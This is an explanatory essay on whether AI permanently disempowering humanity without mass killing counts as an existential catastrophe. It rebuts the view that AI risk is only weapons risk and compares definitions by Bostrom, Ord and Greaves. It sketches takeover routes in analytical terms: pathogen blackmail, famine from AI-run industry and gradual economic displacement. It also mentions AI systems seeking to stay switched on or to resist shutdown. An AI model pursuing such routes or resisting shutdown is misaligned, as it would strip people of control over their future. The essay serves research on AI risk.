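# Permanent human disempowerment by AI without mass killing, as an existential catastrophe

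## The claim that AI can destroy humanity only through existing weapons

Permanent human disempowerment by AI is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems come to control the world's resources and institutions, people cannot regain control, and most of humanity stays alive. Researchers who study threats to humanity's long-term future disagree about whether this could happen and whether it would belong in the same class as human extinction. The disagreement matters in practice because people who set priorities in this field often divide the total risk among its causes, with separate figures for pandemics, nuclear war and, increasingly, AI. Some critics think the separate figure for AI is a mistake because, in their view, AI could end humanity's future only by means that already have their own figures.

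A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. It need not be hostile to anyone. *risk overview of ai in bio research* gives the example of a system whose users ask it to cure cancer but forget to specify that the pill must not also cause Alzheimer's disease. Misalignment worries people more as systems become more capable, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, reviews the usual reasons. People may fail to specify an AI's objective correctly. Even if they succeed, the AI will probably adopt instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims that help with almost any final aim, such as gathering resources or staying switched on. AI might also become far more intelligent than humans in a fairly short time.

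In an AI takeover, AI systems actively seize decisive control from humans. People could also lose control without any seizure, as AI gradually replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. This is called gradual disempowerment.

Extinction risk is the probability that humans die out. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's future, whether or not humans die out. Formal definitions differ on which futures with survivors qualify, and everyday usage is looser. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who quote their "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, may mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research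 agenda, acknowledges arguments for treating futures in which humans exist without flourishing as existential risks, but sets those futures aside, partly on the grounds that most readers would not expect the term "existential" to cover them. People who agree on every forecast about AI can therefore give different estimates of its existential risk.

### The weapons objection

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Many leading experts signed it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a good number of them were independent of the AI industry. A critic can fairly ask why AI is on that list and how it would kill people, when a pandemic kills by infection and a nuclear war by blast, fire,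 radiation and famine.

The weapons objection holds that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only through known weapons, so existing risk estimates for those weapons already include the risk from AI. AI systems are software, the argument goes, so an AI would need some physical means of killing billions of people. Very few such means exist, chiefly pathogens, which can spread without further help from whoever releases them, and nuclear arsenals, which are ready to use. Other proposals tend to be either speculative or too local in their effects. Any death that an analyst attributes to AI would therefore be a death from plague or nuclear war, and already counted under those causes.

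The boldest version of this claim comes from titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) investigated the idea that a hostile AI might build deadly molecular machines. Later, when asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much of AI risk consists of AI helping to create biological weapons, titotal put the overlap in the near and medium term at "nearly 100%". On this view, molecular nanotechnology is at least 60 years away and may prove impossible, so an AI bent on killing everyone would be foolish to pursue it when biological weapons already exist. The physicist also doubted the nuclear route, because few states hold enough warheads, humans have to launch them, and military procedures exist to catch false orders. The likeliest nuclear path would be to fool people into believing that an enemy had already fired. The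 claim therefore rests almost entirely on biological weapons. It concerns extinction in particular, and titotal does not expect an intelligence explosion.

Much of the evidence on AI and weapons fits the view that AI would help people do harm with weapons rather than act alone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* describes a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed a system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* likewise treats AI as a general-purpose capability that changes how biological, cyber and nuclear dangers emerge and interact. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an essay connected with a study of extinction by the research organisation RAND, calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible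 concerns than AI.

Some people who fear advanced AI accept much of this claim. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligent AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. He agrees with an imagined sceptic who objects that the real worry is the destructive use of scientific ingenuity, rather than AI. His deeper concern is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be a possible technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity. AI matters because it might find that technology in years, when people alone would have taken centuries or never found it. Nielsen sees a takeover by a rogue AI as the most discussed instance of this wider problem.

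In the cultist's case, a human gives the order and the virus does the killing, so the risk doesn't need a second entry in the budget. But Nielsen's concession doesn't mean that AI is harmless. If AI makes engineered plagues more likely, the estimate of biological risk ought to rise, and an estimate that ignored AI is too low. The careful critic accepts this and says only that the increase belongs under biology.

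The bookkeeping is easy to state exactly. Let A be an existential catastrophe caused by AI and B one caused by a pathogen. Then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If every AI catastrophe works through a pathogen, the risk of a pathogen catastrophe already includes the risk from AI, so the total risk from the two equals the pathogen risk. With invented figures of 5% for AI and 8% for pathogens, the total is 8%. Adding the two to get 13% counts the 5 percentage points from AI twice.

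The same reasoning limits the AI figure, because an AI catastrophe cannot be more probable than the broader class of catastrophes that contains it. This is a problem for some existing estimates. Ajeya (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, put existential risk at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. Someone who fully accepts the weapons objection must conclude either that the AI figure is several times too high or that the biological figure excludes plagues made with AI's help. The two figures would also be compatible if much of the AI risk came from catastrophes that involve no pathogen, but the critic denies that AI could cause such catastrophes.

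*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a proposal addressed to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates a 12% chance of existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It assigns six percentage points to humans losing control to AI and six to catastrophes that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The critic is plainly right that the points for worsened wars and plagues would be counted twice in any budget that also had nuclear and biological lines. The remaining dispute is over the six points for loss of control. A consistent critic will say that loss of control also turns out to mean deaths from plague once somebody spells out how the AI wins.

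Timing gives one reason to treat AI takeover and biological risk from AI separately. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the biological risk is lowest in the worlds where takeover risk is highest. If AI becomes vastly superhuman quickly, there is little time to make it safe, but there is also only a short period in which it can help human terrorists and cannot yet prevent pandemics. If progress is slow, takeover looks less likely, but that period is long. This is a fair point about terrorists, but a critic can reply that an AI attempting a takeover would also use a pathogen.

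A more common answer is that nobody should expect to predict the weapon. Someone playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen cannot foresee his moves but can foresee losing, and on this view people facing a much more intelligent AI are in the same position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the related point that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. That is true, but it gives no reason to think the threat is probable. Carlsen's opponents can predict defeat because they know his record, and there is no record of conflicts between humans and AI. A strong player can also lose from a bad enough starting position. For example, a mediocre human may beat a chess program that plays without its queen. If the only alternative to plague and nuclear war is a weapon nobody can describe, the critic seems entitled to remain unconvinced.

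### Route and outcome

Another reply does not depend on any weapon, existing or undiscovered. The objection links whether the AI uses a weapon of mass destruction while gaining control with whether most people die. These are separate questions. Each has an answer in any case where AI ends up in control, and the two answers can differ.

| | Most people die | Most people stay alive |
|---|---|---|
| **AI uses a weapon of mass destruction** | An AI has an engineered pathogen made and released to clear people out of its way. | An AI releases a pathogen in one city and threatens others until governments surrender control. |
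| **AI uses no such weapon** | AI-run industry takes the land, water and energy that people need to grow food, and famine follows. | AI outcompetes people in every job, and they lose their bargaining power and then their say in how society runs. |

The example of lost jobs follows what *risk overview of ai in bio research* calls "creeping disempowerment". A takeover by persuasion, fraud or financial power would fit in the same cell. The table excludes a dictator who seizes power with the help of an obedient AI, because a human would still be in control.

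"Most" is a rough dividing line. Mass killing here means the death of a large share of humanity, at least a tenth where a number is needed, so a plague that killed a fifth of the world would count even though most people survived. The outcome discussed below is narrower than the heading of the right-hand column because it involves no mass killing.

The claim that AI can destroy humanity only through existing weapons fully covers only the case of an engineered pathogen that kills most people. It also covers the means used in the blackmail case, which is a pathogen, but an analyst who counts only plagues that nearly end the species would miss that case, because few people die and the lasting damage comes from the surrender. To cover the famine case, a critic has to make the factual claim that AI could not in practice starve humanity without first disarming it by some more familiar means, which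 may well be right.

The double-counting objection does not apply if AI permanently disempowers humanity without using biological or nuclear weapons and most people survive. An estimate of biological or nuclear risk excludes this case because it involves no such weapon, and an estimate of deaths excludes it because too few people die. A critic can still argue that it will not happen, or that it would not be an existential catastrophe if it did.

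### The reply in four premises

The reply to the weapons objection can now be set out as an argument.

1. AI systems could come to control humanity's future without using weapons of mass destruction and without mass killing, whether by seizing control or by gradually displacing people.
2. That loss of control could be permanent.
3. A permanent loss of control would be about as bad as extinction, because it would destroy most of the value or potential of humanity's future.
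4. Estimates that count risk by weapon or by deaths leave this outcome out.

If all four hold, part of AI's existential risk is missing from the figures for pandemics and nuclear war, and a budget that omits it is incomplete. This conclusion is fairly modest, since it would still hold if AI also contributed to plagues and wars, if those contributions belonged under biology and nuclear weapons, and even if they were the larger share of the danger.

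The claim about control starts from the premise that an AI can act on more than human bodies. *biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for ai risk* contrasts pathogens, which attack a body that evolution and medicine have made more or less defensible, with AI, which could also act on computer networks, courts, governments, infrastructure and the economy. It suggests that few of these systems are known to be robust. An AI might still be unable to win control through them, and a critic may insist that any serious attempt would end in armed conflict and so involve weapons after all.

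The other premises concern whether the loss of control is permanent, how bad it is, and whether existing estimates already count it. A loss of control that people could reverse after a generation might be terrible without settling humanity's future. If the loss were permanent but people went on to live good lives under AI rule, someone could accept the forecast and still deny that it describes an existential catastrophe. If existing estimates of AI risk already include futures in which people survive but lose control, nobody has overlooked those futures, but a critic who removes AI from the list of risks would remove them too.

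The first three premises also determine how large the missing entry should be. Let c be the probability that AI gains control without such weapons and without mass killing, p the probability that the loss is permanent given that it happens, and s its badness as a fraction of the badness of extinction. The entry, measured in the same units as extinction risk, is then

c × p × s.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10%, p is 50% and s is 80%. The entry is then 4 percentage points. If c is instead 0.1%, the entry shrinks to 0.04 points, which few people would add to a budget that already has several points for AI-assisted plagues. The "could" in the first two premises therefore covers very different probabilities. A bare possibility is enough to show that the weapons objection is not true by definition, but the entry is large enough to matter only if the probabilities are not tiny.

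The word "control" can also mislead, because it covers losses of very different severity. People already give up some control to software when they let it set prices or approve loans. This requires no weapons, but nobody thinks it is comparable to extinction. A loss that plausibly is comparable would have to go much deeper, and deeper losses may be harder to bring about without force or to make permanent. The argument works only if the same loss is achievable without weapons or mass killing, irreversible, and bad enough to be comparable to extinction.

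## Existential catastrophe: which definitions include survival without control

Whether a permanent loss of control belongs in the same class as extinction depends partly on how existential catastrophe is defined. The definitions are easier to compare using an imagined "custodian case", in which AI systems take permanent control of the world without killing anyone, and eight billion people live on but cannot change course. The AI systems might keep people comfortable and spend the rest of the world's resources on something worthless, or they might do with the future roughly what people would have hoped to do themselves. The main definitions of existential catastrophe do not mention control, so whether the custodian case qualifies often depends on which of these the AI systems do.

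### Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and Ord

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk that, if it came about, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each one), and existential risks are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity. Terminal outcomes need not be fatal. Bostrom's examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison, and for a whole people they include permanent enslavement as well as genocide. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but "endurable" in his scheme, because humanity could eventually recover.

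*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition sets the bar needlessly high, because global mass suffering falls into a lesser class if humanity survives it. The objection is fair when the suffering ends and people recover, but a permanent loss can meet the second half of the definition even if nobody dies.

Bostrom also listed ways such a disaster might happen. Two of them involve a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose designers gave it bad goals. If it wipes out humankind, that is a "bang", his word for sudden extinction. If it takes over and carries out its goals, that can be a "shriek", in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. He also classed a repressive world government as a shriek and noted that the people who control the first superintelligence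 might found it, which would not be an AI takeover.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revises the 2002 definition. It keeps premature extinction and rewords the alternative as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". It also replaces the earlier categories, including bangs and shrieks, with four classes built around technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. The first two are human extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, a good start later goes permanently wrong.

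The custodian case could fall into either of the middle two classes. If the AI systems hold technology at its present level for as long as people exist, that is permanent stagnation, of which one of Bostrom's examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. If they develop technology fully and use it badly, it may be flawed realisation. "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw later, which is true in the custodian case by stipulation. "Dismally" means that the world achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, which the case as described leaves open.

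Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where intelligence is the capacity to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. AI systems able to govern the world would presumably qualify, so their rule would not automatically destroy the potential that concerns him. They might realise it themselves, though he does not assume they would. One of his examples of flawed realisation is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, where arguably nobody is left to enjoy the wealth.

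Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested Bostrom's definition against two imagined regimes. In the first, a totalitarian government uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Bostrom's definition correctly places the catastrophe at the start of the regime, since most of the damage happened when the regime became inescapable. A definition based on extinction places it at the eruption. The second regime leaves a slight chance of escape. Such a takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss was not permanent, as Bostrom's definition requires.

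Cotton-Barratt and Ord solve this by treating potential as a matter of degree. They define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability. On this definition, the second regime causes one existential catastrophe when it takes power, and another if the remaining hope of escape later disappears. They use "value" for whatever people care about and want in the world, so someone who thinks a good future must include self-government can count its loss directly. Someone who cares only about how well lives go will count it only to the extent that lives go worse.

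*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It lists three forms, which are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, described as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to the EA Forum entry on dystopias, Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into undesired, enforced and desired ones, depending on whether none, some or most of the actors in them want them to exist. An AI takeover that people resent but cannot undo resembles an enforced dystopia. If people gave up their influence step by step because each gained by doing so, but everyone disliked the result, the world would resemble an undesired dystopia. A contented population under AI rule could be in a desired dystopia, provided its world contained little of value.

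Ord's explanation of his wording comes closer than the other definitions to making control itself the issue. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a commentary on the book, reproduces the passage. Humans, Ord writes, are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons, and humanity's potential is what it "can achieve through the combined actions of each and every human". In an interview with Fitch, he compared humanity's possible future with the position of chimpanzees, an intelligent species that lives at the mercy of another. In the custodian case the combined actions of eight billion people can no longer alter the course of civilisation, so their potential in this sense looks destroyed even if life is pleasant. But Ord adds that if humans create new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. The verdict then turns on whether the AI rulers respond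 to moral reasons. (Whether such successors could make up for what people had lost is a separate question about value.)

### Why extinction is too narrow

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) first considers defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. She finds two faults with this definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. And if humans evolved into a different species that was as intelligent and as sentient (capable of feeling), that alone would be no cause for concern. She revises the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She added the requirement of sentience to Bostrom's wording, so the survival of unfeeling machines would not prevent extinction in her sense, however intelligent they were.

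Neither version covers the custodian case, because eight billion intelligent and sentient people are still alive. Greaves considers extinction too narrow a definition for the same reason that Cotton-Barratt and Ord do, and gives three examples of futures that seem similarly bad to extinction. In the first, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the second, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control, and most future people have very poor lives. In the third, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. The oppressive regime is closest to the custodian case, except that the custodian case does not specify very poor lives.

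She also points out that some people doubt extinction would be very bad. On some views of population ethics, the theory of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, it is unclear how much is lost if future people never exist. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to condemn extinction, and some people think humans harm other species so much that an early end would be an improvement. Even people who hold such views may want a word for the permanent regime, and a concept tied to extinction would not give them one.

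Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad or worse, whether or not anyone dies. If her assumption is false, the definition needs a different benchmark. The third premise of the reply to the weapons objection, that a permanent loss of control would be about as bad as extinction, also relies on extinction as the benchmark.

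### Judging before and after the event

Greaves's first candidate for an evaluative definition is based on how bad an event turns out to be, rather than how bad it was expected to be. An event is an existential catastrophe under this definition if it causes humanity's future to lose a large fraction of its value, where that value is whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

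Under this definition, nobody can be certain at the time that an existential catastrophe has happened. If AI systems take control in a way that looks permanent but people recover control 50 years later, there was no existential catastrophe, although any sensible observer would have concluded that there was one. The definition may also be too broad. Greaves imagines that helping someone across the road leads, through a long and unpredictable chain of effects, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. The definition would count the helpful act as a catastrophe, which seems a little odd.

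Greaves rejects counting only the harm contained in the event itself, because most of the loss from an existential catastrophe falls across the whole future. The deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami, but a peaceful transfer of power to AI might do no harm on the day itself. Counting only immediate harm could therefore exclude such a transfer even if most of the loss came later.

Her next candidate replaces value with expected value, judged in advance, and so resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. They had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which express how likely something is given the evidence a person has. Write V₀ for the expected value of the future before an event, V₁ for its expected value given the event, and Vₓ for its value if humanity went immediately and painlessly extinct. The event is an existential catastrophe if

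V₀ − V₁ > α × (V₀ − Vₓ),

where α is the fraction that counts as "large".

Suppose AI systems take control of the world. There is a 90% chance that people never regain control, and if they never do, 80% of the future's value is lost. If they do regain it, assume for simplicity that nothing is lost. The expected loss is

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72%.

The formula gives the same result if one sets extinction at 0 and the future without a takeover at 100. The expected value after the takeover is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28, a fall of 72.

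Whether an expected loss of 72% is large enough depends on α, which Greaves deliberately leaves vague. She suggests that one might set it at 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. The takeover is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if it is 90%. Even if the loss of control were certain to last, the takeover would not qualify at 90%, because AI rule would preserve a fifth of the future's value and the expected loss would be only 80%.

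The choice between hindsight and foresight also changes risk estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this takeover is 10%, and set α at 50%. Judged in advance, the takeover itself counts as the catastrophe, so the existential risk is 10%. Judged afterwards, it counts only if people never regain control, so the risk is 9%. Weighting that 9% by the 80% loss gives an expected loss equal to that of a 7.2% chance of extinction.

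The 72% figure also depends on people having given the takeover almost no chance beforehand. If they had already thought it 90% likely, the expected value of the future would have been only 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 28 = 35.2. The takeover would reduce that to 28, a fall of about 20%, which fails to meet even the lower threshold. Greaves notes that an event whose probability is already close to 1 may not count, because it is nearly the status quo. This looks like a serious problem for a gradual loss of control, in which each step may seem small and predictable. The natural repair is to judge the whole process against the probabilities that held before it began. Greaves suggests something similar for catastrophes that everyone already knows about. A takeover that happened long ago produces no further fall in expected value today, but it can still be called an existential catastrophe relative to the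 evidence at the time.

A definition that uses expected value still has to distinguish causing a disaster from revealing one. In a case Greaves calls Secret lock-in, a dictatorship uses powerful AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else keeps planning a revolt until they discover the truth years later. If the definition updates probabilities in the ordinary way, by conditioning on the discovery, permanent dictatorship becomes much more probable and expected value collapses. The discovery itself then counts as an existential catastrophe, although the catastrophe seems to be the earlier lock-in.

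Greaves instead uses an operation called counterfactual imaging, which shifts probabilities according to what an event would cause. Discovering that a dictatorship is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe, while the takeover still does. AI systems might likewise make their position irreversible before anyone noticed, and a definition that required people's expectations to fall would not identify when this happened.

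Greaves's preferred definition is "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She adds "permanent" to exclude an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people, who all die without descendants, and life then returns to normal. The definition excludes this case because expected welfare is not lowered across the rest of the future. She does not mean the word to require that recovery be strictly impossible, although how small the chance must be is a separate question.

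### What "potential" means

Bostrom and Ord both speak of lost potential, and Greaves considers three ways to make "potential" precise. One is the value of the best future that remains possible. She objects that almost nothing becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction an extremely unlikely quantum event could in principle restore humanity. A more practical objection involves a dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the takeover, so this definition implausibly implies that no potential has been lost.

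Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future, which makes the definition the same as the previous one. On the third reading, potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this reading because humanity does not follow that course in many of the feared scenarios, including permanent dictatorship. Her objection seems weaker for AI rule than for human dictatorship. Human dictators are part of humanity and could step down, so there would be no dictatorship if humanity acted as well as possible. In the custodian case, people may act as well as they can and still change nothing. The third reading would then count the loss of control as a loss of potential, unless "humanity" includes the AI systems, which could also step down.

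The table applies each definition to two versions of the custodian case, one in which the AI rulers waste most of the future's value and one in which they use the future as well as people would have. The last row uses only the first reading of potential, since the second would repeat the row above.

| Definition | AI rulers waste most of the future's value | AI rulers use the future as well as people would |
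|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002: potential curtailed | Yes | Probably not, since the AI systems are also intelligent life from Earth |
| Bostrom, 2013: potential for desirable development destroyed | Yes, as stagnation or flawed realisation | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: loss of expected value | Yes | No, unless self-government is a large part of value |
| Ord: longterm potential destroyed | Yes, as an unrecoverable dystopia | Depends on whether the AI systems are moral agents |
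| Greaves: extinction of the species | No | No |
| Greaves: premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life | No | No |
| Greaves: loss of realised value | Yes, though nobody could be sure at the time | No, unless self-government is a large part of value |
| Greaves: loss of expected value | Yes, if the evidence makes a lasting loss likely enough | No, unless self-government is a large part of value |
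| Greaves: best possible future lost | Only if escape is strictly impossible | No |

Survival without control can count as an existential catastrophe under every definition in the table except the two based on extinction, but only Ord's wording comes close to making it one automatically.

### Existence and contested values

One might object that a risk that threatens nobody's existence should not be called existential. Greaves has some sympathy with this, but responds that the objection supports choosing another word for the broader concept, which would still need a definition. She adds that the broader concept does concern the existence of something, perhaps a flourishing future for humanity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, because everyone understands it.

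Established usage in the field is broad. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry gives two examples, human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism. The ARCHES research agenda prefers a narrower sense, limited to extinction, and critics may reasonably reserve the term for that. An estimate of extinction risk rightly excludes the custodian case, so anyone who wants to know how likely humanity is to lose its future also needs an estimate that includes it, whatever that estimate is called.

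I think the worry about values is the more serious of the two.

 

Bostrom concedes that his concept is partly evaluative. Extinction and stagnation have descriptive criteria, but identifying a flawed realisation requires a view about what is worth realising. He compares the concept to "democracy", which clearly does not apply to a jar of pebbles but requires a value judgement in harder cases.

The custodian case is one of the harder ones, and Bostrom's figures show how much the judgement can matter. He gives 10³⁴ years of biological human life as a lower bound on what the accessible universe could support. Eight billion people confined to the Earth for the billion years it may remain habitable would live 8 × 10¹⁸ years. If value is the sum of all good lives, and the AI systems do nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe, they have destroyed all but a tiny fraction of the future's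 value, even if those people are all happy. Someone who cares how well people live but not how many there are might see almost no loss. The EA Forum entry similarly says that under classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness, a world in which everyone permanently enjoyed the life of today's most privileged citizens might count as a dystopia, because so much more was attainable.

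A critic can fairly say that the term "existential catastrophe" sometimes assumes a contested theory of population ethics. The term is least open to dispute when the verdict doesn't depend on that theory, as in Bostrom's example of a small population that ekes out a miserable existence in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. Nearly everyone would call that a dismal failure. There is no such agreement about a future in which people live comfortably under AI control, and those who call it an existential catastrophe should explain what has been lost.

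Bostrom treats moral disagreement as a form of uncertainty. People may be wrong about what makes a future good, so they have reason to preserve their ability to find out and act on what they learn. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that will grant humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they would risk choosing a future that only seemed best. AI rulers who permanently carried out today's best guess would create the same risk, with no opportunity to correct a mistake. This gives people with quite different values a reason to consider the loss of control bad, though it doesn't show that it is nearly as bad as extinction.

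Another option is to define existential catastrophe without reference to values. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw possible advantages in a purely descriptive definition, for example in scientific settings that discourage talk of value. She is unconvinced, because people who disagree about values would then agree on which events qualify but still disagree on how bad they are. She would rather keep the general concept evaluative and use it to motivate separate, less value-laden studies of particular events, such as AI scenarios in which a state of affairs becomes permanent. People who disagree about population ethics can still investigate together whether humans under AI rule could change course.

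## Permanent disempowerment: kinds, degrees and irreversibility

Whether humans under AI rule could change course depends on what they had lost and how firmly the AI systems held it. "Disempowerment" covers several losses, and people could live with some of them, or undo them, more easily than others. The philosopher Adam Bales separates the main kinds in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems seek and gain a great deal of power, and asks what people would lose as a result. He doubts this assumption. He guesses that AI won't seek power without limit, partly because he is sceptical of some of the arguments that it will, and partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

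### Power over people and power to do things

Power-over is the ability to make other people do things they would not otherwise do, as a guard can with prisoners. Power-to is the ability to do a broad range of things, and money, land, skill and health all add to it. Someone alone on a fertile island might have plenty of power-to and no power-over.

Power over others isn't always objectionable. In an example Bales borrows from the philosopher Amy Allen, a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent and the coach acts for their good, so the coach doesn't disempower them. Bales therefore reserves *domination* for illegitimate power over others. He doesn't settle what makes power illegitimate, but thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of those under it.

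*Incapacitation* is the loss of an important kind of power-to, the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes being able to get food and shelter, form friendships and find some meaning in what one does. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation. Either loss can occur without the other. If AI-run industry took the farmland, it would incapacitate people without giving anyone an order. Residents of a comfortable colony might live as they pleased but have no say in its government.

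Each loss also comes in degrees. Bales imagines that humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People would still have a flourishing society, but they would have no say in most of what happened. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on how undesirable it would be. That in turn depends on whether the AI civilisation is morally good, and on whether morality demands that vast resources go to good ends when possible.

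### Why AI's gain need not be humanity's loss

One argument that AI will disempower humans is invalid because the meaning of "power" changes partway through. Its premises are that power has a "dual nature", so that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that AI systems will gain power. The conclusion is that humans will lose power.

The claim about dual nature is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without a victim, but false of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients become healthy, and both can then do more than before. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, which is a reason to seek power-to. With the two meanings separated, the premises are that one side's power *over* others means a loss for those others, and that AI will gain power *to* do things, and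 nothing about humans follows from them. Even if every gain did mean a loss for somebody, Bales adds, the losers might be animals.

There are two ways to repair the argument. AI systems might use their abilities to gain power over people, either to direct human labour or to stop people from switching them off or building a competitor. Or they might gain or use resources in a way that leaves people with less. Gaining resources doesn't always have this effect, since a new mining technique can increase everyone's supply of metal. But it does when the resources are stolen, or when only a limited amount is easy to obtain.

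Both repairs depend on further facts. For AI to want power over people, it must be strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to benefit from their labour or fear their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone, and suspects that it may not exist, since any system able to rule people might have no use for them. The case is also simplest if the AI gains more from force than from trade. The argument from resources works best if some systems have "broadly-scoped" goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A trading system that must advise on one share purchase within the next minute has modest needs, while one that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more resources. Many systems with narrow goals might together have a similar effect, even if each uses few resources.

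Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if one accepts the assumptions of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. The first premise of the reply to the weapons objection therefore needs both a forecast of very capable AI and some account of why that capability would come at people's expense.

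### The position of chimpanzees

Like Ord, the philosopher Leonard Dung compares humanity's possible future to the position of chimpanzees, and he uses the comparison to explain what disempowerment means. He defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. He thinks the most likely such condition is extinction. In the other, people survive but are to AI what chimpanzees are to humans. Humans form their goals without regard to what chimpanzees want. Whether a group of chimpanzees keeps its forest depends on what people decide about farming, mining and conservation, and the chimpanzees have little or no influence on those decisions.

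Bales's terms help show how much this condition can vary. A chimpanzee in a laboratory cage is dominated, and one whose forest has been cleared by loggers is incapacitated. A chimpanzee in a well-guarded reserve may be neither, since it feeds, mates and raises its young much as its ancestors did, but it has no part in the decisions that keep the reserve open. A new government or a rise in land prices could lead to the reserve's closure, and the chimpanzees could do nothing to prevent it.

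The comparison with chimpanzees is more useful for describing disempowerment than for predicting how long it would last. Chimpanzees can't understand how humans came to control their forests, and they can't organise against it. People under AI rule would remember that things had been different. They could write, plan and bargain, at least at first, so they would probably try harder to recover control and might have a better chance.

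### Four hard cases

In the first case, AI systems run the economy and pay everyone a generous income, but no human can change a law. These people are disenfranchised. Most of them are not incapacitated, although anyone for whom a good life includes taking part in politics has lost something in that respect too. Whether they are dominated depends on what the word means. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are dominated if others can control them illegitimately, even if nobody does, so on his view these people are dominated. Bales takes no side but concentrates on domination that somebody actually exercises, and in that sense people whom the AI systems leave alone are not dominated.

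In a subtler version, elections continue but AI systems shape what voters believe and want. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. That distinction seems hard to maintain in the extreme case. If AI systems determine what people want, and people vote for it, the AI systems hold the influence over the election.

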